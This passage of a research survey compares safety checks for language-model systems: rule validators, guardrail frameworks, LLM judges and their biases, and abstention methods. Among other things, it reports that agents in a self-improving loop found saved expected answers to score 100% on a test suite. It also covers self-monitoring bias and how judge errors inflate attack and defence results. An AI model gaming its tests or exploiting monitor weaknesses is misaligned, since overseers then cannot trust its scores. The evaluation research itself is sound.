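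Most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the gate that blocks ineligible cancellations. Reddy and colleagues compared rejections with the benchmark's reference solutions and found that all 161 rejections by this gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the gate for baggage changes were. The two gates are equally consistent, which illustrates the warning in *ToolGuardian* (2026) that a deterministic check can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* recommends testing rules on scenarios written by someone else.

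A database check also adds little if the tool already enforces the policy. In tau2-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes, and adding a set of retail gates changed the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. The unguarded system in an agent study may therefore already contain validators, and the study should list them.

The last kind of validator runs the output. A test suite executes a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code, but only on the inputs that someone chose. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier system that turned written policies into code and rewrote the code until it passed tests, which the system had derived from model-written examples. Its assurance, they argue, reaches only as far as those tests. (A test result can also serve as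 one vote in a panel of checkers, which belongs with disagreement gates.)

### Why a framework's name is not enough

Developers often assemble these checks with a framework such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* offers trained safety models, prompts for a general language model and services from other companies, and NeMo Guardrails also supports regular expressions. Guardrails AI uses "validator" more broadly than the definition above, applying it to all its checks, including some that run a trained classifier or a language model. NVIDIA also lists Guardrails AI as an integration, so one framework can run inside the other.

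A single configuration can mix these types. In an example from NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, a language model assesses the user's message, a second check looks for jailbreaks, and a third masks sensitive data. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a setup that detects personal data and forbidden patterns without calling a language model.

If a paper names only "NeMo Guardrails" as its baseline, readers can't tell which safety checks it used, if any. According to NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations*, the "default" configuration applies no safety checks and passes requests straight to the model, so it is equivalent to the unguarded baseline. The "content-safety" configuration runs a version of the Nemotron guard from the previous section on inputs and outputs.

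Red Hat ran two configurations of NeMo Guardrails on the same attacks and harmless prompts. One used regular expressions and the other used DeBERTa, a small trained classifier.

| | Regular expressions | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Recall | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time per decision | 14 ms | 45 ms |

The published figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks. Blocking every prompt would therefore have been more accurate than using the regular expressions, so a new method could beat this configuration and still perform poorly.

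A study that uses a framework should publish the full configuration: the software version, the checks and their order, any models, prompts and thresholds, and what happens when a check fails to run. It should also adapt the framework's sample prompts. NVIDIA tells developers to use its sample self-check prompts only as a starting point, so a baseline that runs them unchanged is weaker than what a careful developer would deploy.

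### A refund assistant

Suppose a shop lets its assistant refund up to $100 per order without human approval, and only to the customer who placed the order. Before the refund tool runs, a validator looks up the order and the login record and applies these rules:

- Reject the call if the customer has not passed the identity check or the order belongs to someone else.
- Escalate the call to a person if this refund plus earlier refunds on the order would exceed $100.
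- Otherwise, allow the call.

A verified customer with a $240 order writes that a manager has already approved a full refund. The assistant accepts this claim and proposes the refund, which the validator escalates. The validator never reads the customer's message, so no wording can change its decision. Reddy and colleagues saw this benefit on a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. With the gates, the agent succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, while no setup without them succeeded more than once in 16.

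The validator guarantees that the assistant cannot refund more than $100 on an order without a person's approval, but only if every refund goes through this tool and the records are complete and up to date. For instance, if two $80 refunds on the same order run at the same moment, both may read the total refunded so far as zero and pass.

The validator cannot check much of what matters to the shop, such as whether the goods really arrived broken or whether the person at the keyboard stole the customer's password. It also doesn't stop the assistant from promising the full $240 in its reply, or from issuing store credit through another tool.

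Filling some of these gaps requires a model. If the shop decides to refund only damaged goods, and the order record has no field for damage, a language model could read the customer's description and record whether the goods were damaged. *ActGov* similarly uses fixed rules to make the decision and a model to extract some of the facts they use. The rules are still readable, but the check can now repeat the model's mistakes. A study of such a check should report how often the extracted facts are wrong.

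A correct rule also fails if its data is incomplete. If the software passes only the latest part of the session to the validator, and the customer proved their identity earlier, the validator wrongly rejects them. If the record of earlier refunds is missing instead, the total is too low and the validator allows a refund that breaks the limit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the first kind of failure in practice, tracing wrongful rejections to a digest that had dropped order status and customer authentication. The gates in that study were model calls, however, not fixed rules.

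Developers therefore have to decide what a validator does when data is missing or the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call if the gate itself fails, which avoids new false positives. For refunds, escalating to a person would be safer.

Translating a policy into rules can also introduce mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a language model do this, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. No customer could then be authenticated. Their software checks for such faults before any rule takes effect, and repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer.

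### Rules that overrule a judge

Wahi argues that validators should have authority over a judge in systems that improve themselves. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions of another, and a judge's scores help decide which version to keep. The rewriting can exploit the scoring instead of improving the work. In one of Wahi's test suites, agents found saved copies of the expected answers and scored 100%. After losing access to those files, they scored 68.1%.

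Wahi addresses this by running fixed checks before the judge evaluates a proposed change, and the judge cannot override a rejection. The checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for new instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the required output format is unchanged. If a change passes both the checks and the judge, the system reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

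The paper is a field report by a single author, Wahi, who counted 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds on ten test suites. The judge's approval was unreliable, since six of the 13 were changes that the judge had approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The total of 13 is weaker evidence for the fixed checks. Two of the rejections happened because the rewriting model's instructions permitted more examples than the check did. Wahi also counts the placeholder incident, but writes elsewhere that the automated selection had accepted that change and a person caught it. There was no comparison run without the checks. On some suites a model judge determines the pass rate, so a fixed rule for reversing changes still depends on that model's verdicts.

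Wahi also measured six rounds of attempts to improve a judge of code quality. Four rounds of rewriting its criteria produced no gain in exact agreement with the reference scores. Asking for the reasons before the score, instead of after it, then brought agreement to 51.9%, compared with 46.3% at the start. That is a gain of three code directories out of 54, measured in single runs, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

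Wahi proposes replacing the single judge with four roles: one collects facts, one argues for a high score, one argues for a low score under fixed caps, and one decides. Wahi has not tested this design and makes no claim about its performance.

### Are validators too simple to be baselines?

For some tasks, a reviewer could fairly object that validators are an outdated baseline that any modern method will beat. No list of patterns can define a harmful request, and Red Hat's regular expressions did far worse than a small classifier at recognising attacks.

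The refund limit is different because the rule is the requirement. With correct records, the validator makes no mistakes about the limit, so a learned check can at best equal it and will usually be slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that asks a language model to verify each action that changes data, the average run took 74% longer, while their own rules run in microseconds. If a requirement can be written as a rule, a learned check has to outperform that rule to justify its use. It might do so when records are incomplete, for example, but the study has to show this. If a policy mixes exact limits with matters of judgment, the study should report the two parts separately, because a good average could hide violations that a simple rule would have prevented.

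Even imperfect rules can catch actions that models miss. Yang tested every possible group of three judges, drawn from four, on 560 actions that should be blocked. Across all the groups, adding the 174 rules caught 86 missed cases, while adding the fourth judge caught 22 (the same action can count in more than one group). These totals treat escalation to a person as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the totals are 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge. A researcher who proposes adding another model to existing checks should therefore also test adding rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) has a useful design for this. It compares two model-based guards that both include explicit rules, and it also tests the rules alone.

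Rules can also be a weak baseline if nobody puts work into them. A blocklist of 50 patterns in Yang's study missed 85.7% of the actions it should have stopped. Researchers should write the rules from the policy and the same development data they use for their own method, fix them before testing, and report how often each rule is right. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their gates from the policy but evaluated them on the same tasks, which may inflate the results. They add that their gates return the reason for each rejection to the agent, which may account for part of the gain. If a proposed check gives the agent reasons for its rejections, the validator it is compared with should do so too.

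## Language models as judges

A shop can write its $100 refund limit as a fixed rule, but it can't do that for "be honest with customers". Developers often use a judge for criteria like this. They can change its criteria by editing a few sentences of the prompt, without the training a guard model needs. Unlike a validator, a judge has to interpret the wording, and its interpretation can be wrong or vary between runs. Guards that take a policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, fall between guard models and judges.

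A study can use a judge as one of the safety checks it compares, or as the reference scorer that decides which outcomes were harmful. Using the same judge for both can reverse the study's result, as an example below shows.

### From criteria to verdict

Im published the full configuration of a judge that decides whether a customer-service agent handled a conversation successfully. It works as follows:

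1. The prompt tells the model to return pass or fail with a reason. One version of the prompt also contains the company's policy.
2. The software adds the evidence: the customer's reason for making contact and the conversation, including tool calls and their results. It keeps only the first 600 characters of each result and cuts the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters.
3. The model writes its verdict in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
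4. The software extracts the verdict from the first JSON object in the reply. If it can't read one, it records a fail.
5. The software runs the judge twice and counts a split decision as a pass.

Each of these choices can affect the results, so a study should report all of them. Im tested two of them. Counting split decisions as fails moved agreement with human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points. Removing the length limits changed the verdict on 8 of 120 conversations.

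Other judges return a score. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 and 2 cover refusals and irrelevant answers, 5 and 6 cover partial or ambiguous help, and 9 and 10 cover direct, detailed help with something harmful. A study then needs a threshold, as it does for a guard's score. A judge can also compare two responses and pick the safer one, though their order may affect its choice.

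### Repeatability is not accuracy

Im used this judge on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, each of them one customer's conversation with an agent. The episodes cover 90 airline and retail tasks, two agent models and four arrangements of gates, with three runs of each combination. Four evaluators scored every episode:

- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference solution.
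- The judge reads the conversation.
- A second version of the judge also reads the policy.
- The boundary evaluator, a fixed rule, compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether one occurred.

When Im ran the judge twice on the same episode, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly repeatable, and a check that passes every episode is too. The published counts imply that this judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 episodes, or 96%. Passing all of them would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time.

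Native scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the database. They then settled their disagreements in a meeting.

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

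Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Even after clarifying the criterion for policy compliance, the two annotators reached a κ of only 0.31. They agreed on 74% of episodes, but both called most episodes compliant, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. These labels are too uncertain to rank the evaluators on policy compliance, and Im does not rank them on it.

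The other labels are more useful. Eleven episodes contained a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify, and 55 were fully correct. The table shows the results for judges given full transcripts. Im weighted the agreement figures to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Evaluator | Agreement with humans on task correctness | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
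|---|---|---|---|
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Adding the policy barely changed the two weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, so strict that it caught every forbidden write but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

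The boundary evaluator's record on forbidden writes is perfect by definition. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the task called for no write and one occurred, which is exactly what the rule tests. Across all wrong decisions about writes, the rule missed 29 of 53. In 25 of these, the task called for a write but the agent got its content or timing wrong. The rule also relies on the benchmark's record of which tasks call for a write, which a live service would have to create. The result shows that judges can pass serious errors in a conversation that looks normal, at least with these three OpenAI models and this basic prompt, but it doesn't show that a simple rule can replace a judge.

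The study also used a judge as a safety check. Before each write, GPT-4.1 mini read the policy and a digest of the conversation and could object. In one arrangement, the software only recorded the objection. In another, the agent could revise the action twice, and the write then went ahead even if the judge still objected. In the strictest arrangement, if the judge still objected, the software blocked the write and passed the case to a person.

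Without gates, forbidden writes occurred in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), 58 of them in airline tasks. The strictest arrangement did not reduce them significantly. In retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it turned 17 correct outcomes into wrong ones and 4 wrong outcomes into correct ones, as scored by the boundary evaluator. This difference was not significant after correction for Im's eight tests.

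The incomplete digest probably contributed. It kept only the first 800 characters of each message, and 59% of the retail tools' results were longer than that. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the judge rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. Im did not fix the digest and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how well these gates would work with complete evidence.

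### Position, length, style and self-preference

A judge can also respond to features of a text that are unrelated to safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models on 2,303 pairs of responses. In one test, they added an apologetic refusal to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked the models which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R tended to prefer the original.

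A second test compared responses from two different models and measured how much each feature changed a model's share of wins. Adding an apology changed it by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the responses changed it by up to 29. Fake citations lowered it by up to 8 points. Length changed it by less than 2.5 points, which is surprising because judges of general quality often favour longer answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened responses without changing their meaning, whereas in earlier studies the longer answer could also be the better one.

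These judges date from 2024, and current models may behave differently. The apology effect still matters when comparing safety checks, because some checks rewrite responses. A check that only adds an apology to harmful text could appear to make it safer.

Trained classifiers have similar problems when studies use them as reference scorers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses in different styles, and a human annotator confirmed that the labels still applied. Rewriting the responses to read like stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harmful responses, but the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged rose from 12% to 18%. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 responses.

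Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to measure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a conflict of interest when a model scores a safety-filtered version of itself. But a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be unable to tell which is right. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose it. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the other model's. With this control, 51% of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

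On one set of reading questions, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30%, and gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher one. The tests covered tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarizing, so they don't establish how large the effect is in safety judging. They also require a judgment of which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), one of the studies re-examined, used three other language models for this and acknowledges that more capable models might be more reliable.

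*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested for self-preference in a safety task. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether replies from eight AI counsellors were harmful. The two judges agreed on 60% of the replies by GPT-3.5 and 62% of those by Gemini 2.5. The paper argues that self-preference would have produced more agreement on OpenAI's models. This is doubtful, because if GPT-4o mini had been lenient towards GPT-3.5, it would have disagreed with the other judge more often. The low agreement is more informative, because one judge must be wrong whenever two yes-or-no verdicts differ, so the judges' error rates on these replies add up to at least 38%.

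A model's rating of an action can depend on where the action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code and computer actions. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own previous turn than when it appeared in a user message in a new conversation. When a model rated its code in the same reply that produced it, its ROC AUC for separating working code from faulty code fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

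The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, mostly from other sources, so these tests can overstate how well a model will monitor itself. A study of self-monitoring should therefore have the model judge actions it has just produced. As a baseline, the same model should also judge those actions in a new conversation.

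### One judge in both roles

Suppose researchers propose check A, which blocks every response that judge J calls harmful, and compare it with check B, a guard model. They test both on eight responses:

| Response | Human label | Judge J and check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful instructions | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2. Harmful instructions after an apology | harmful | harmless | harmful |
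| 3. Harmful instructions told as a story | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| 4. Partial harmful instructions | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| 5. Refusal that explains the danger | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| 6. Short refusal | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 7. Soup recipe | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 8. History of a weapon | harmless | harmless | harmful |

According to the human labels, B is right on six responses and A on five. Judge J scores A as right on all eight and B on three. It counts B's correct verdicts on responses 2, 3 and 5 as mistakes.

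Using a related judge may not help much. Suppose judge K makes the same mistakes as J on responses 2 and 3 but no others. K is more accurate than J, but A still wins seven to four by K's labels.

The effect has a simple formula. Let e be the share of cases that the check gets wrong, s the share that the scorer gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts on the same case always match, so

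measured accuracy = 1 − e − s + 2b

The check's true accuracy is 1 − e, where e is its error rate. Its measured accuracy is higher than this whenever the check shares more than half of the scorer's mistakes.

A method can also benefit from a judge's mistakes by making repeated attempts and keeping the one the judge scores best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that this inflates the reported success of some attacks. A defence that regenerates a response until a judge approves it would have the same problem if the study used that judge to score the results.

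One automated scorer flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, but human annotators considered only about 22% of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other scorers did little better than chance on average. Because the sample contains only responses that the first scorer had flagged, it is harder than a typical test set, and the scorers would probably do better on ordinary responses.

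The paper corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the scorer's precision. This removes false alarms but ignores harmful responses that the scorer missed. Dividing the result by the scorer's recall also accounts for the missed responses, if precision and recall were both measured on responses like those in the study.

### An independent scorer, checked by people

The remedy is a reference scorer that is independent of every method under comparison and has been validated against human labels. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), for example, used a Claude model as its judge and tested no Anthropic models. A person then labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed with a κ of 0.86 on whether a response gave harmful help.

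The paper also had GPT-4o score 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of them, but κ was only 0.67. Both called fewer than 10% of the responses unsafe, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. A second judge is a useful check, but only the human labels can reveal mistakes that both judges make.

Researchers need to validate the scorer on their own responses because the direction of its errors varies. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless responses and missed only 3 of 186 harmful ones. All 43 were refusals that went on to discuss the danger or suggest alternatives. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) made more errors in the other direction. Out of 270 responses, it missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The paper reports these as a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of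 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. Its precision figure implies that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

*SARSteer* argues that because its judge overestimates harm, its defence must work at least as well as reported. This is true only if the judge wrongly flags the same share of harmless responses with and without the defence. A defence that shortens refusals could reduce false flags and appear to prevent harm that never existed. Researchers should validate the judge separately on the output of each method they compare.

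### Four judges on the same backbone

Lin and colleagues provide a good model for comparing judges as mechanisms. They ran four judges on the same small language models and scored them against 11,100 human-labelled responses to jailbreak attempts:

- Pair Judge makes a single call and returns a score from 1 to 10.
- Align Judge also makes a single call but has a more detailed safety rubric.
- JailJudge combines several judging agents through voting and further steps.
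- The proposed multi-agent judge screens out clear refusals, picks five relevant safety aspects, and has a critic and a defender argue about the response before a final judge scores it.

Because the backbone stays the same, comparing Pair Judge with Align Judge shows the effect of the prompt, and comparing Align Judge with the multi-agent judge shows the effect of the added procedure. The multi-agent judge had the highest average κ of the four judges. On Qwen3 14B, its κ was 0.73, compared with 0.55 for JailJudge at a slightly higher cost. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 0.76 with a single call, but the multi-agent judge cost 46% as much. In an earlier version of the paper, with 12,000 responses, the multi-agent judge's κ was 0.09 to 0.18 higher than JailJudge's on all four backbones reported.

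Lin and colleagues also varied the number of debate rounds on Qwen3 14B:

| Version | κ | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| No debate, most other steps removed | 0.52 | $0.60 |
| No debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| 1 round | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| 2 rounds | 0.71 | $3.60 |
| 3 rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| 5 rounds | 0.72 | $4.66 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the gain from debate. The three-round judge uses more than three times as much computation as the version without debate, and the study has no baseline that uses the same amount on repeated calls to a simpler judge, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. The study also chose three rounds using the same benchmark that measures the result, so the final figure is slightly inflated.

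The trained classifiers did much worse, with a κ of at most 0.35, and Llama Guard 3's κ was close to zero in the earlier version. This is hard to reconcile with the test by Eiras and colleagues, where the same guard classified 92% of the original responses correctly. Differences in the attacks or in how the researchers ran the guard could explain the gap, so the result is weak evidence that judges outperform guard models.

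The human labels may also favour some judges. Annotators reviewed a response again if the first person's score differed by more than two points from the scores of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek judges. The reviewers did not see the models' scores, but a human mistake that contradicted these judges was still more likely to be corrected than one that matched them. This would raise the measured agreement with the human labels for GPT-4o and any judge with similar errors.

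## Abstention: declining to answer

Abstention is for cases where the system may be unable to answer correctly, whereas guard models, validators and judges look for something wrong with a request, a response or an action. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline when they should, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. No policy forbids the question, but any specific dose would be a guess.

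One broad definition of abstention includes "I don't know", replies that add caveats, and replies that answer only part of the question. A study should state which of these it counts, because a reply with a caveat still gives the user an answer.

### Three boundary cases

Abstention is easy to confuse with refusal. The chatbot might tell the dog's owner "I can't help with that" because it lacks the dog's weight (abstention) or because its rules forbid dosing advice (refusal). Adding the weight to the question can distinguish the two, since only a chatbot that had abstained would then give a dose. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know, counts policy refusals separately. With its standard prompt, they made up 67% of the replies from one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without the separate count, readers could have mistaken these refusals for caution about facts.

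Abstention is harder to distinguish from blocking when software outside the model withholds the answer. A program might generate two answers, compare them, and show the user "I don't know" if they conflict. This works like a block, but it is abstention because the reason is doubt about the answer.

If a pharmacy's AI assistant replies "please ask a pharmacist" and nothing else happens, it has abstained. If the software also sends the question to a pharmacist who will reply, it has escalated, and the study has to count the pharmacist's time and mistakes as well.

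### Coverage and selective risk

Most abstention methods give each answer a confidence score s and withhold the answer if s is below a threshold t. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong or harmful:

coverage(t) = answers with s ≥ t / all questions

selective risk(t) = bad answers with s ≥ t / answers with s ≥ t

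The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Risk falls as the system answers fewer questions if the score is useful, but stays flat on average if the score is random.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 100 of the answers are harmful. The table compares three ways of declining some of them.

| Rule | Answers given | Harmful answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
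|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Decline 300 at random | 700 | about 70 | 70% | about 10% |
| Decline 300 by an informed rule | 700 | 20 | 70% | 2.9% |
| Decline 800 by a weaker rule | 200 | 10 | 20% | 5% |

Random abstention removes about 30 harmful answers without making the remaining answers any safer. Researchers who reported only the number of harmful answers would credit it with a 30% reduction. They would also rank the weaker rule above the informed one, because it gives 10 harmful answers rather than 20. Researchers should therefore compare methods at equal coverage and include random abstention as a control.

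On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated (stated falsehoods) on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama also declined far more often, with 69% coverage compared with Gemma's 97%. If Gemma had declined at random until its coverage matched Llama's, it would still have hallucinated on about 41% of questions, so Llama's advantage did not come only from answering less.

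Selective risk also depends on what counts as a bad answer. Confidence scores predict errors, but accurate weapon instructions are harmful because they are accurate. Abstention is therefore a suitable baseline for checks that prevent harmful mistakes, such as wrong doses, but a poor one for checks that prevent misuse.

### Where the confidence score comes from

**Token probability.** A model's probability for its own answer is the product of its token probabilities. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often average the tokens' log probabilities instead. The score works best when there are few possible answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In open-ended answers, the probability is split among different wordings of the same fact. *On the Fundamental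 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities higher than its accuracy justifies.

To decide which answers to withhold, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or look for hedges such as "I think". Unprompted hedges are weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.56. The published figures imply that withholding every hedged answer would have reduced coverage to about 83% and the error rate from about 44% to 40%. Asking for a percentage can work better, though *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the wording of the prompt matters. Good calibration is not enough, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which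 answers to withhold.

**Spread of sampled answers.** A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Semantic entropy measures this spread after grouping answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, with p_k as the share of samples in group k,

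H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Three different dates give H = ln 3, or about 1.1, and three identical ones give 0. The method needs several model calls for each question and misses mistakes that the model repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and the correct answer is 1. (Disagreement between different models is a related signal, which belongs with disagreement gates.)

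**Trained probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the models answer an unsolvable one. A probe can use such information but requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

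**Conformal thresholds.** Conformal abstention is a way of choosing the threshold for any of these scores. The developer runs the system on n labelled questions and picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers given, W, satisfies

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. With 500 labelled questions and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

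The guarantee covers all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 250 of the 500 and 24 of those answers are wrong, its selective risk is 9.6%, almost twice α. A system that never answers also meets the guarantee, so a study still has to report coverage. The guarantee assumes the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if users start asking about new subjects or attackers choose questions to exploit the system.

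### AbstentionBench and later tests

Researchers can test abstention by asking answerable questions and checking whether the system declines the ones it would get wrong, or by asking questions that no system could answer properly. AbstentionBench takes the second approach, with some answerable questions mixed in. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the missing-context questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

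Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (recall) ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. Larger models in the Llama family did almost no better than smaller ones. The study also compared two reasoning models with the models each was built from, which holds the backbone fixed. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer.

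These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The effect may also depend on how developers train for reasoning, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention.

AbstentionBench also showed that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly lowering precision. Any study of a more complicated method should include such a prompt as a baseline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows why. It combined an instruction to abstain with a further mechanism and tested them on 100 questions that the system was always supposed to decline. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced no hallucinations. Adding the mechanism helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing its hallucinations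 from 6 to 4. A system that always abstains would have scored 100%, so the test cannot detect excessive caution.

*Know2Guess* measures excessive caution. Qwen3 8B abstained on every question it should have declined, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5 9B abstained on 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. A test that measured recall alone would have reversed the ranking and put Qwen3 8B first.

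Questions about things that don't exist are easy to generate, and *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' behaviour on them is a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare but real concepts. This addresses the concern that such questions are too artificial to reveal much about ordinary use. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and counts only questions the model had answered correctly in every earlier run. This separates a failure to abstain from ignorance of the subject.

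Scoring free-text replies adds its own errors. AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a reply abstains, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy at 88% on a hand-labelled sample. *TIAR* (2026), which uses the same judge, gives the figure as 82.3%. Differences of a few points between methods could easily come from the judge's errors.

### Aspect-Based Causal Abstention

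When GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?", all three answered "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, argue that a model may have other relevant knowledge that its most familiar answer hides. Their method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention (ABCA), tries to bring it out by asking from several perspectives, or aspects, such as written historical records:

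1. One instance of the model proposes aspects and a second criticises them. Together they give each aspect i a weight w_i.
2. For each aspect, the model writes two chains of reasoning and samples four answers. A statistical estimator turns the answers' log-probabilities into a reliability score τ_i.
3. The software converts each aspect's best answer into a vector and finds the weighted average direction. It then computes the average angle between the answers and that direction, Σα_iθ_i / Σα_i, where α_i = w_iτ_i and θ_i is the angle for aspect i.
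4. If the average angle exceeds 0.5, the system abstains because the answers conflict. If the average direction is close to that of phrases such as "I don't know", it abstains for lack of knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers.

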